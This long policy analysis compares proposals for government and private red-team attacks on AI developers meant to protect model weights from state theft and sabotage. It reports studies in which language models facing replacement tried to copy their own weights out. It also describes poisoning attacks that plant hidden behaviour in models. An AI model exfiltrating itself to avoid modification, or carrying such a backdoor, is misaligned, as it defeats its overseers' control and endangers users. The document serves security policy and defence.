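Gladstone AI's claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer is less directly based on testing. It cites a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence, along with public cases such as that of a Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. That case shows that people inside these companies do steal for China, but not that anyone has taken a model's weights.

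Insiders also told Gladstone that states were regularly stealing weights. Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with the fact that no stolen model had turned up elsewhere, and thought it very unlikely that every thief had kept quiet. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at one developer had used similar reasoning, telling a colleague that Chinese theft was no concern because no Chinese model resembled the company's work. The story reached the newspaper through an insider and Edouard Harris, so it is weak evidence about that company. The official's reasoning is also weak, because an intelligence service could study stolen weights, or use them for its own hacking, without releasing a product that resembled them.

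### Blacked-out passages and unnamed sources

Harris and Harris say their sources asked them not to name the data centre components or the methods of attack, because the attacks would be so cheap and damaging. They also randomised the length of each redaction so that readers could not use it to work out the missing words. In several places they offer to brief people privately.

Gladstone AI gives less explanation for leaving most interviewees unnamed. One former researcher told Gladstone that developers were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government, which would be reason enough for those still in the industry to stay anonymous.

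These are good reasons, but outsiders still can't check the most alarming claims. An engineer at another company can't work out whether the $20,000 attack would succeed there, and nobody can ask the former OpenAI researcher for the red team's report. Gladstone also chose which remarks to print, though it included some dissent, such as that of an OpenAI researcher who thought executives fully understood the danger of espionage but didn't care.

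### The case for asking people who have done it

Gladstone AI's argument for using former state operators starts with the secrecy of state methods, which cloud companies, chip designers and AI developers don't know about and can't look up. A company that designs its own test will therefore leave those methods out and may pass for that reason. Even the standards that protect US government equipment against side-channel attacks are classified.

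Gladstone AI believes that only intelligence, defence and national security agencies can find and fix the most serious weaknesses. A former military security specialist told Gladstone that AI chips couldn't be considered safe from states unless the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, or the CIA had helped to design them.

The site visit supports part of this argument. The operators quickly noticed a threat that, according to the authors, every widely cited assessment had missed. It is less clear that only a former operator could have noticed it, because the authors don't report sending a second group, such as experienced commercial testers, through the same building.

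Secrecy also limits how much former operators can help Fenwick, because the law may bar them from describing attacks they know about. Harris and Harris propose that the government brief developers regularly on threats and find a way to declassify useful information quickly. That would help Fenwick's defenders, but it wouldn't settle whether former operators can imitate a state attacker.

Every operator who was asked agreed that nobody knows whether a capability is real until someone has used it against an adversary. They were talking about offensive operations, but by the same standard the cheap strike on the data centre remains unproven.

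### The tests Gladstone recommended

The 2025 recommendations are scattered through the report. Those that involve testing or checking are as follows:

| Target | Test | Who carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Red-teaming, penetration tests and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an attack | People with experience of state sabotage operations, including current and former special forces, in coordination with the government | During design and construction |
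| Small prototypes, such as eight AI chips on a simulated network | Red-teaming and penetration tests | No tester named | Before the larger version |
| Side channels in new data centres | A search for weaknesses, with no method given | Intelligence and security agencies, with AI, chip and data centre experts | From design to completion |
| Developers' software and networks | "Very robust" penetration testing | The NSA and private red teams | No interval given |
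| The national project's chain of command | Checks for foreign influence or duress, and on the leaders' communications | Left as an open question | Left as an open question |

Harris and Harris give the NSA a role in testing, whereas RAND's 2024 benchmark names no government tester. They want the agency to work directly with every leading developer "alongside private sector red teams", but this wording leaves unclear whether the NSA would attack a developer's network itself or advise the developer while a private firm attacked it. These would be very different tests, because a private firm doesn't have the NSA's tools.

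Gladstone AI doesn't specify what access the testers should have, how long a test should last or what would count as a failure. It also sets no deadline for fixing what the testers find, which is surprising given the former OpenAI researcher's story.

Gladstone AI's advice for data centres is more precise about timing because some protections against side channels depend on the building's layout, such as the distance between the servers and the walls. If testers discover after a data centre opens that its servers are too close to an outside wall, the operator may need a new building. Several teams were studying whether an existing data centre could reach the necessary level of security, and they had tentatively concluded that it could not.

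With prototypes, developers would make some of these discoveries earlier. A developer could set up a single chip, or a group of eight, let a red team attack it, and correct the design before ordering thousands more. Gladstone AI expects some prototypes to fail and wants funders to accept this. A group of eight chips can reveal a flaw in the hardware or its software, but a red team can't use it to test whether attackers could bribe a data center's night staff or get in through its loading dock.

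The report's advice on testing at the design stage applies to data centres meant to serve leading models by the end of 2025, eight months after publication. Harris and Harris note that construction can take well over a year, so most of these sites must already have been past the design stage when the report appeared.

No amount of testing would catch everything, because a red team that arrives when the data centre is finished would have to find changes that someone made in a factory years earlier. Inspectors can examine equipment as it enters the data centre, but Gladstone AI considers this inadequate against a country that makes many of the parts. It is particularly worried about a small controller chip that manages each server and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's supply of these chips. A former intelligence official told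 Gladstone that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to its final installation.

### Attackers who leave a trace

Harris and Harris accept that no data centre can be impenetrable. They want defences against sabotage that are good enough for the United States to identify the attacker, so that it can credibly threaten to retaliate. A red team could test this by trying to disable a dummy component without leaving evidence of who sent the team. Fenwick might stop the attempt and still fail the test if it couldn't tell a foreign service from a criminal gang. Attribution is less useful after a theft, because retaliation doesn't bring the weights back.

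Gladstone AI also believes that defence alone cannot protect a national project. It wants a counterintelligence team to look for spies inside and outside the project and act against them, including through offensive operations abroad. It acknowledges that this could escalate a conflict, but argues that building superintelligence would probably provoke rivals anyway.

A red team shows what a spy could do at Fenwick by acting as one, while a counterintelligence team might find a real spy. If that team finds nobody, Fenwick may have no spies, or its spies may be skilled enough to avoid detection.

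If China has people inside every leading developer, as Harris and Harris believe, RAND has a stronger case for giving testers an employee's login. Such a test would still miss some leaks. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could pass another a valuable training method in a ten-minute conversation, which no test of Fenwick's servers would detect.

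## IFP's proposal for quarterly attacks by US agencies

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a third proposal from 2025, Nevo asks the US government to run quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which its own agencies attack strategically important AI systems with real techniques. This is clearer than Gladstone AI's proposal, which didn't specify whether the NSA would attack developers itself or advise someone else who did. The Institute for Progress published Nevo's essay in The Launch Sequence, its collection of policy ideas about AI for science and security.

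The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead the exercises. Cyber Command runs the military's operations on computer networks, and the CIA recruits human sources. Between them, the agencies would use zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). They would also log in with insider credentials to find out what a rogue employee could do. The government would then require rapid fixes for critical findings.

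Nevo's one reason for using government agencies is that commercial penetration testers cannot reproduce advanced state techniques. Gladstone AI made a similar argument, based on the secrecy of those techniques. Nevo doesn't compare government and commercial teams, and the proposal is only two sentences long, so most of the design work remains to be done.

Nevo gives a second reason elsewhere in the essay, though without applying it directly to red teams. A developer suffers only part of the harm when someone compromises its model. If a foreign state plants a backdoor and saves it for a war, the backdoor doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind its competitors. In 2025, Nevo found little sign that companies planned to spend that heavily anyway. Google DeepMind had promised only SL2 for a model that could substantially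 help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for comparable models. A company in that position has little reason to hire attackers who will find problems that are expensive to fix, and it may leave those problems unfixed, as OpenAI did if Gladstone's source is right.

### What changed after RAND's report

Nevo was also lead author on RAND's 2024 report, so the differences between the two documents show how the same expert's advice changed with the audience.

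| | RAND's benchmark (2024) | Nevo's essay for IFP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main attackers | An elite outside team | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA |
| Interval | None for the outside team | Quarterly |
| Repair | Advised, and explicit only for some tests | Compulsory and rapid for critical findings |
| Employee credentials | Yes, from SL3 | Yes |
| System design and source code | Yes, from SL3 | Not mentioned |
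| Separate test of each security layer | Yes, from SL3 | Not mentioned |
| Harm to prevent | Mainly theft of weights | Theft, malicious modification and sabotage |

RAND was advising companies, whereas Nevo's essay is addressed to the US government, which can order its own agencies to carry out the attacks. Quarterly attacks would also avoid the gaps between outside tests that RAND's advice allowed.

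Nevo's two sentences don't mention white-box access or layer-by-layer testing. Both may carry over from RAND's SL5 benchmark, which the essay keeps as its goal, but an agency could follow the sentences exactly and leave both out. It would then spend much of the quarter learning how Fenwick's network fits together. A state operation of RAND's fourth class lasts a year, so a three-month exercise needs the kind of head start that design documents provide.

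### Preparing for SL5 before deciding to use it

The exercises are part of a national programme that Nevo proposes for the following two to three years, in which the White House would coordinate the defence, intelligence, energy and commerce agencies. The programme aims for "optionality", meaning that the United States would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to deploy them, depending on how dangerous or strategically important AI becomes. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't slow AI down, and that a government that waited for the danger to appear would still be years away from protecting the models.

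Much of the programme would provide targets for practice attacks. The smallest are hardware testbeds, where specialists would subject AI equipment to penetration tests, side-channel measurements and break-ins. Either the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would maintain the testbeds.

The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would next fund or build pilot facilities, which would run finished models but not train new ones. Engineers could test individual SL5 components and train staff there, and the government could move a model in if it discovered after training that the model needed protection. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does its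 national laboratories.

The quarterly exercises fit this plan a little awkwardly, because most of the other items produce tools that developers could leave unused, while the exercises would require developers to fix weaknesses straight away. The exercises could also begin before any SL5 building exists, since Nevo considers each item worth doing alone. Starting early would be useful because officials deciding whether to deploy SL5 would want to know how easily their own agencies can steal model weights under developers' current security.

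Starting with a pilot facility would be easier because the government would own it, so no company would have to agree to the attack. But attacking an isolated building that only runs finished models can't show whether hundreds of researchers at a training cluster would accidentally reveal something.

### One exercise at Fenwick

Before the government could test Fenwick in early 2027, someone would have to put it on the list. Nevo doesn't say who would do this or what makes an AI system "strategically important".

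"Quarterly" could also mean either that the agencies attack every important developer four times a year or that they run one exercise a quarter, moving from company to company. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists five American frontier developers. Testing all five every quarter would take 20 exercises a year, which would be possible only if the agencies had enough staff. Testing one each quarter would mean attacking each company every 15 months, less often than RAND's yearly review at SL1.

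The agencies would need legal authority to carry out the attacks. Nevo names no statute that would provide it and doesn't propose a new one. All three agencies work mainly against foreign targets, and the National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any internal security function. Congress could authorise the attacks, or Fenwick could sign an agreement permitting them.

Nevo makes repair compulsory but doesn't say whether a developer such as Fenwick could refuse the exercise. Even if Fenwick agreed, it could consent only for itself. A team imitating a foreign intelligence service would also want to attack the firm that maintains the cooling system and the cloud company that owns the building, and each would have to agree separately.

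Banerjee and Aarne have their own plan for government-led red teams. Their main concern is tampering with models, but the intelligence teams in their plan would break into the same clusters and development systems that a thief would. One or two large developers would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. From the third year, the government could require participation from developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. The agencies could therefore gain experience with volunteers first, but the developer with the worst defences could decline to take part for two years, or longer if it met neither condition.

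Each attack needs rules written in advance, partly because a mistake could interrupt service for Fenwick's customers. RAND's SL5 benchmark also calls for multiple armed guards around the weights, and from SL4 up, staff have instructions for reporting a suspected break-in, in some cases to the FBI. The rules must keep a guard from shooting an officer with a forged badge, without warning so many people that the defenders expect the attack. Nevo doesn't say what the rules should be. For attacks on the training process, Banerjee and Aarne would use an isolated copy, because spoiling a real training run could waste millions of dollars, but they aren't confident that the copy would be realistic enough.

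In the attack Nevo describes, a CIA officer might talk a maintenance worker into carrying a device into the building while an NSA team uses a zero-day to get past Fenwick's outer defences. Another tester, logged in as a researcher, might look for a way to copy the weights.

Using a zero-day in an exercise creates problems for both the NSA and the AI company it attacks. At SL4, RAND calls for monitoring logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing, so a company that met this standard would keep a permanent record of what the NSA's tool did on its network. If the company employs a spy, the spy may be able to read it. Compulsory repair adds to the problem when the flaw is in a widely used operating system. The company can't fix it without the vendor, and once the vendor fixes it, the NSA can no longer use it abroad. Nevo doesn't say whether findings from the exercises would go through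 the government's process for deciding which zero-days to keep.

Instead of using real zero-day exploits, the agencies could use the zero-day cards from Nevo's interview with 80,000 Hours. Each card stands in for an exploit, so the agencies can keep their real ones secret, but a test with cards can't show whether Fenwick's monitoring would detect a real exploit.

The agencies could also use only tools whose exposure would do little harm. Banerjee and Aarne support their plan by citing a precedent for this, a classified military exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. In 1997 an NSA red team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of the organisation that eventually became Cyber Command. The exercise shows that a government red team can force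 the government to act. However, it is poor support for Nevo's claim that testers need techniques only states have, because the NSA team succeeded without them. A good commercial team might have done as well. The agencies' secret methods become valuable once a developer can withstand ordinary ones.

The essay has no rule on what testers should take if they reach the weights. Copying the real file would give an intelligence agency Fenwick's most valuable asset, which might make a developer nervous. The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, and it wants broad access to them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Access for testing is not the same as possession of the weights, but Fenwick would probably still ask the team to steal a dummy file of the same size.

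Nevo doesn't say who may read the report written after each attack. Another part of the programme would speed up security clearances for key people in the industry, which would let some managers at the tested company see a classified version, but the engineers who have to fix the flaw may not be cleared. Most researchers in the United States with a doctorate in AI were born abroad, according to the Institute for Progress (2025), and those who aren't citizens generally can't get a clearance. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. Rivals would learn from the tested company's mistakes, but its customers and investors might never hear that it had failed.

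The next step is repair, for which "rapid" and "critical" need definitions. Nevo gives neither a deadline nor a penalty for missing one. RAND suggests seven days for installing critical updates on production systems at SL3, which is reasonable for a software patch but not for a flaw in the building's layout. A workable rule would also specify whether Fenwick could keep running the model during repairs.

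The quarterly schedule implies that the attackers return after three months, but not that they retry the route Fenwick has just closed, and they may prefer a new one. If they don't check the old route, the only evidence that it was closed is Fenwick's own claim.

The proposal also does not define a pass. Suppose the team breaks the code approval system, cannot get past the interface chip, and sets off an alarm two days later. Fenwick passes if the criterion is whether anyone took the weights, but fails under RAND's rule that one broken layer fails the system. If the criterion is how quickly the defenders noticed, the result depends on whether two days is acceptable.

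The definition may hardly matter for the first few years. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems and also defend them against the most capable states. If that is right and the agencies are competent, every developer should fail. It would be more informative to measure how much help the attackers needed. Banerjee and Aarne suggest something like this for their exercises on model tampering. The first rounds would give the attackers full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and later rounds would remove these advantages until the defenders could detect and block the attack. Fenwick might find that it can stop an outsider with a researcher's stolen login but not one with an administrator's. Its security team would then know what to work on next, whatever later passes might prove.

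### IFP's earlier submission

In March 2025, before the Sprint essay, the Institute for Progress (IFP) had asked for less in its recommendations to the government for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build data centres that draw at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return the companies would accept security requirements.

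IFP acknowledged that existing federal security standards would not be enough against the most sophisticated attackers. It therefore proposed that agencies help companies directly, including with penetration testing. The Department of Defense would also build a pilot SL4 cluster, partly to try out "red-teaming protocols". IFP thought that SL4 was probably achievable within a few years. It did not specify which agency would carry out the attacks or how often.

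A developer could consent to quarterly attacks in exchange for land and quick permits in a compute zone. IFP never linked the attacks to the zones, and a developer that built elsewhere would not have to accept them.

### Whether the exercises survive in 2026

The Institute for Progress (IFP) returned to weight security in August 2026, in a report on the risks of automating AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues published a shorter version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. IFP wants the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres such as RAND to agree on guidelines for protecting weights at SL4 or SL5. They would test the guidelines in a government facility, which could also house a company's weights in an emergency.

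The quarterly exercises are not among the 23 recommendations. IFP refers to them only indirectly, by sending readers to Nevo's essay for how to scale up the secure facility. A government could follow the 2026 recommendation exactly, producing guidelines and a prototype, without having to test either by attacking it.

Elsewhere in the report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the intelligence agencies red-team a data centre that could prove to a rival country what its chips are doing. The agencies would look for ways to cheat, perhaps by disguising a training run as ordinary customer traffic. The data centre would be in a separate building from the secure cluster, because some of the verification equipment could give spies extra ways in. IFP also lists a proposal for an AI Security Office, which would test American AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour.

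IFP still accepts the reasoning behind the exercises. It also proposes a contest in which teams try to defeat each other's verification equipment, but warns that the contestants could not replace red-teaming by intelligence services. It cautions that carrying out an attack probably won't reveal that someone could blackmail an employee or tamper with the hardware before delivery, whereas experts who reason through the design on paper might notice. This caution applies equally to Nevo's exercises.

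IFP doesn't explain why it dropped the schedule. One possible reason is that Fist and colleagues want every recommendation to cost little if the feared risks never arrive and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. Compulsory attacks on private companies by three security agencies would have difficulty meeting the second condition. IFP may also have wanted guidelines to be agreed first, since testers can do more when they have guidelines to test against.

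By then, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) had given a more definite idea of what the facility might look like. It describes an SL5 building that runs finished models, with the system divided into strict partitions joined by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The Institute for Progress quotes RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, but it now considers this design feasible with existing technology and has high confidence that the building could protect weights for five years.

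That confidence is based on analysis, since RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping. A prototype would be a good first target for Nevo's exercises because it would be small and in government hands. Its software would also be fixed, so less would change between quarterly attacks, although fixed software is harder to repair quickly.

Federal guidance lags behind both IFP documents. The NIST study by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, was still a draft for public comment in July 2026. The NSA works more closely with AI companies than it did when Nevo wrote. In December, Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* that the agency was working with them against foreign intelligence services. Developers that already cooperate with the NSA would be the most likely to volunteer for a first exercise.

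## What CNAS and other policy groups proposed

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has written about AI model theft since 2023. Its papers recommend testing AI models and improving security at the companies that hold them, but they hardly ever recommend red-team attacks on those companies. CNAS comes closest to IFP's quarterly exercises in one sentence of *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers.

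CNAS takes no institutional positions, so each paper gives only its authors' views. CNAS researcher Caleb Withers wrote or co-wrote three of the four papers compared here, so the papers' agreement counts for less than it would if each had different authors.

CNAS was also one of the institutions behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its open questions include whether red-team exercises can find most of the serious weaknesses and how to get organisations to act on the lessons. Both questions matter for a developer trying to keep out state attackers.

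### Better security, without an attack to check it

*Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, July 2023) advised the White House science office that thieves and hackers would probably target frontier models because the models are valuable and easy to copy. It recommended that developers at least follow a basic standard such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It also proposed requiring data centres able to train frontier models to meet minimum cybersecurity standards.

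Ordinary companies use these two standards, and Fenwick could follow either one without being tested by a red team that imitates a foreign spy service. The advice doesn't set a higher standard for developers worried about state attackers, possibly because it came ten months before RAND published its full scale for ranking attackers and defences.

Fist and colleagues suggested ways to enforce their advice. The government could make good security a condition of its contracts, and a new regulator could license the release of frontier models. Ideally, it would also license their development, partly because a thief could spread a model before its release. To get a licence, a developer might have to carry out risk assessments and let outsiders evaluate its models. They didn't mention a break-in test in the licensing proposal, though it could have been one of the conditions.

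Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that states have more reason to steal models as the models get better at hacking, so each advance makes the weights both more valuable and harder to protect. Anthropic had acknowledged that its systems were not yet hardened against advanced state attackers. Withers thinks this acknowledgment probably shows that Anthropic was more open than its competitors, not less secure.

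Withers also describes the model itself as a possible attacker. In simulated scenarios, researchers let leading language models discover that they would probably be modified or replaced by models with different goals. Given the opportunity, most of the models sometimes tried to copy their own weights to an outside server. Withers concludes that a sufficiently capable model could become an insider threat.

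A red team could test for this by giving a model the same permissions as a Fenwick engineer and telling it to get the weights out. The blue-dye software in RAND's SL4 benchmark does something similar, but it tries only the routes that someone has programmed into it, while a model could look for others. Withers's recommendations don't include such a test.

Instead, Withers wants developers to improve their security as their models become more valuable, government agencies to prioritize information security when they buy AI, and intelligence agencies to watch for threats to leading models. Withers also wants the government to consider whether and when to step in, for instance by offering developers help from the NSA or from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. That help could include a red team, or consist only of advice and a list of known threats.

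Buying only from secure companies is sensible, but the buyer needs a way to tell which companies are secure. Suppose an agency reads Fenwick's security documents before signing a contract, and approves the company because they describe a strict limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The documents don't mention the unlimited line for monitoring the power equipment because nobody on Fenwick's security team knows about it, though a red team might have found it.

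### Government testers for models

CNAS is much more specific about testing models. Withers wants Congress to let a government body evaluate frontier models itself or compel others to do so, while protecting developers' intellectual property. The evaluators might find out whether Fenwick's latest model can hack a bank, but not whether someone could steal the model from Fenwick.

Withers gives three reasons for involving the government in evaluating models, and they apply just as well to testing a company's defences. One evaluator may find a dangerous ability that another misses. Developers have a conflict of interest because they are under pressure to release their models. The government has secret information about how adversaries operate. Nevo and Gladstone AI used similar arguments to justify simulated government attacks on developers.

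The same is true of Withers's criticism of a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required developers training models with 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to report their red-teaming results. Withers objects that this would let developers decide how much testing to do and how well. A rule that made Fenwick report its penetration tests would have the same weakness, because Fenwick could comply by hiring two consultants for two weeks and reporting that they found nothing.

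Egan and colleagues also want the government to be ready to require model testing if voluntary cooperation breaks down. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would do much of the technical work, and its annual budget would rise from $10–20 million to $59.2 million.

The larger budget would pay for 100 CAISI staff, including ten information security specialists and ten experts on what AI can do in cyberattacks. RAND thinks a single developer at SL4 needs a security team of about 100. Even then, CAISI would struggle to red-team several developers while also testing their models.

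Rules written for model evaluators don't always suit red teams either. Fist and colleagues advised in 2023 that an evaluator's pay should not depend on the results, whereas Nevo wants red-teamers to earn more if they succeed. Both can be right, because a bonus for favourable results gives an evaluator a reason to overlook problems, but a bonus for reaching the weights gives a red team a reason to keep trying. A regulator that applied the evaluators' pay rule to everyone who tests an AI company could make the red teams less persistent.

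Testing a model can also make it easier to steal. If a developer sends its weights to an outside evaluator, a spy could steal them from either organization. Fist and colleagues therefore prefer that evaluators work on the developer's premises under secure conditions.

The most recent of the four papers, CNAS's *Red Lines* (Daniel Remler, 2026), recommends that the US Department of Energy set up a classified programme of adversarial testing for advanced Chinese AI systems. It also recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each system within 72 hours of its release.

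This is the only one of the four papers to propose a classified attack programme, but its targets are models whose weights anyone can download, so nobody needs to steal them. A team attacking these models would learn a lot about how they behave but very little about how to breach security at an American data centre.

### Stress tests for AI companies

The sentence closest to IFP's proposal is in a passage about preparing for AI emergencies, where Egan and colleagues mainly recommend regular tabletop exercises for officials and companies. CISA's partnership with industry held two such exercises in 2024. The first included the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and both helped CISA write a guide to sharing information about AI security.

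Egan and colleagues also suggest that the government could run more adversarial exercises to test how ready AI companies are for national security threats. They compare these exercises to regulators' stress tests of banks. They don't say which agency would run them, how often, or what a company would have to achieve.

Being ready to respond to attackers is also different from being able to keep them out. Fenwick might do very well in the exercise by calling the FBI within an hour, disconnecting its servers and briefing the White House by the evening. But if the attackers had copied the weights the week before, none of these steps would recover the stolen copy.

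The comparison with bank stress tests is less helpful than it sounds, because those tests don't involve an attack. The regulator describes an imaginary recession and works out whether the bank would still have enough capital. In an equivalent test, Fenwick might consider a foreign spy service with two zero-days and an administrator's login, then estimate how long it would take to notice the intrusion. The test would be cheap enough to repeat every quarter, but Fenwick would base its answer on how it believes its defences work, and if that belief is wrong, probably only an actual attack would reveal it.

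Egan and colleagues do not propose a regular schedule or a numerical threshold. Bank stress tests have both, and both would be useful in a test of AI companies.

### Learning from real attacks and employees

Egan and colleagues also want a permanent board to investigate serious AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to demand information from companies. Such a board could provide better evidence about state attackers. They want the government's definition of an AI incident to include attacks on AI systems, so the theft of a model's weights would probably count.

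Their template is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated how Chinese state-backed hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023. Microsoft's first public explanation of the cause was wrong. In April 2024 the board reported that a series of avoidable errors had let the hackers in and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

An investigation like this shows what a state did with its own tools and as much time as it wanted, which no hired red team can fully reproduce. But someone has to suffer the attack first, and notice it. The board was also slow and couldn't force companies to cooperate. It had completed only three investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

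Egan and colleagues also want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers. A bill introduced in May 2025 would cover employees who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, including one to national security. This could matter for red-teaming because employees could tell the government about unfixed flaws with less fear of losing their jobs. According to Gladstone AI's source, for example, managers at OpenAI knew for months about a flaw that red-teamers had found, but didn't fix it. As of November 2025, the bill had not made it out of committee.

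### Intelligence teams break in and private firms tamper

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to red-team AI developers, starting with those that volunteer. Unusually, their plan divides the work between two kinds of team.

The purpose of the red-team testing is to find out whether an attacker could secretly alter a model. In an attack called model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable. In model subversion, the attacker gives it hidden behaviour. For example, a coding model might add subtle security flaws whenever it recognises software written for the US government.

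Attacks like these usually have two stages. The attackers first get into the developer's systems, perhaps with a stolen password or an employee's help, and then use that access to change what the model learns. Ordinary red teams are good at breaking in but tend to know little about machine learning. Specialists in attacks on models know how to corrupt training but may never have run an operation like a state's. Banerjee and Aarne think people who are expert in both are too rare for a programme to depend on them.

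The proposal therefore assigns the break-in to teams from the intelligence agencies, who would target stores of training data, computing clusters and the systems used to develop models. Private firms such as Palisade Research, Gray Swan AI and Trail of Bits would do the tampering, starting with access that an attacker might have gained. The Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies would run the whole programme.

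An intelligence team might steal a Fenwick researcher's login, use it to reach the training data, and then stop. Meanwhile, Palisade might receive a similar login to an isolated copy of Fenwick's training system. It would try to poison the data without Fenwick's staff noticing, then check whether the resulting model misbehaved.

This arrangement lets Palisade do its part even if the intelligence team fails to get in, so Fenwick will still learn what would happen if a better attacker succeeded. Similarly, RAND's rule for testing security layers is that testers attack each layer as if the others had already failed.

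The two results are hard to combine. Suppose the intelligence team gets a login that can read the training data but not change it, while Palisade starts with one that can do both. Both teams could then report success without showing that an attacker could get in and poison the model. To show that, Palisade would have to start with the same access that the intelligence team obtained. Banerjee and Aarne don't require this, and they want the results classified, so Palisade's staff might need security clearances to learn what that access was.

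A real attacker also has to stay hidden through both stages. Fenwick's analysts might miss the stolen login on Monday but become suspicious on Thursday, when the same account starts editing files. An exercise that gives each stage to a different team doesn't test this, because the first team has finished by Thursday.

An attacker can tamper with a model without breaking in, by putting poisoned text on public websites and waiting for developers to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne say they aren't sure how a red team should test attacks on this early stage of training. Later training might remove the bad behaviour. If it didn't, and the team had poisoned a real model, the developer might have to restart training at enormous cost.

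The intelligence team's half is more useful for preventing weight theft, but it is incomplete. A thief has to take far more data out than a saboteur has to put in. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights. The documents averaged 1,150 tokens each, for a total of 287,500 tokens, or about a megabyte of text. A one-terabyte model is nearly a million times larger.

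Many of RAND's defences depend on the model's size. A limit on outgoing data could delay a thief for years, but it wouldn't stop a saboteur from bringing in a megabyte. The intelligence team could therefore complete every task in the plan without testing Fenwick's limit. The simplest solution would be to have the team also try to get a dummy file the size of the model out of the building.

Banerjee and Aarne describe the exercises as "periodic" but don't say what counts as passing. They also want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels, based on SL3, SL4 and SL5, but don't propose using the exercises to determine which level a developer meets. A developer could therefore claim to meet the highest standard even if it had just lost to the intelligence team in an exercise.

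### Standards, monitoring and insurance

Two other groups share the concern about weights but rely on other methods. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, responded to Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos Preview model had hacking abilities too dangerous for public release. Rosen and Covino believe most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

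Rosen and Covino ask for technical standards for high-security data centres and a small pilot facility that would run models securely. The pilot would show whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. Their proposal doesn't include a red-team attack on the facility, so the pilot could show that Fenwick can afford the measures without showing that they work.

The NSA would also offer to help developers and data centres detect threats. It knows a lot about foreign hackers and might recognise one in Fenwick's network. But this kind of monitoring finds attackers, not weaknesses that nobody has used yet, so the unlimited line to the power supplier could stay open for years.

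Rosen and Covino recommend red-teaming for the government's own networks. CISA and the NSA would use AI systems to carry out far more penetration tests and red-team exercises than people could manage alone. Similar systems could presumably test Fenwick's network every night, which would largely eliminate the long gaps between tests, but they would be less useful for finding out whether a guard takes bribes.

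*Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, reports on a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts. The experts thought that many AI companies still had the sort of security expected at a university or start-up. They were particularly worried that companies can take a long time to notice a break-in, or learn of it only from an outsider.

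A red team could measure that. If it spent six weeks inside Fenwick's network before anyone noticed, Fenwick would have a detection time to improve on, even if the team never reached the weights.

In its summary of policy options, the Federation of American Scientists suggests phasing in security standards for model weights "through procurement, evaluation, and access controls". The summary doesn't specify whether "evaluation" means an audit, a test of the model or a simulated attack on the company. The federation presents the options for discussion and doesn't claim that the experts endorsed them.

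Many of the experts also doubted that companies would voluntarily pay for enough security, because the company bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. They suggested remedies including legal liability and insurance. An insurer that would lose money if someone stole Fenwick's model might insist on a serious red-team exercise before selling a policy. But the insurer would probably struggle to set the price, since nobody knows how often states attempt such thefts or what one would cost the country.

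### The proposals compared

The table includes recommendations that don't involve a test, to show what was proposed instead. An empty cell means the recommendation doesn't cover that point. The entries for Remler and the Federation of American Scientists are based on the summaries of their reports.

| Proposal | Tester | Target | Interval | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues, 2023: developer security | | Frontier developers | | At least a basic cybersecurity standard |
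| Withers: developer security | | Frontier developers | | Security in line with the value of their models |
| Withers: model evaluations | A government body, or others it compels | Frontier models | | |
| Egan and colleagues: model testing | Developers and third parties, including the government | Dangerous abilities of models | Before release | Adequate safeguards |
| Egan and colleagues: stress tests | The federal government | Companies' readiness to respond | | |
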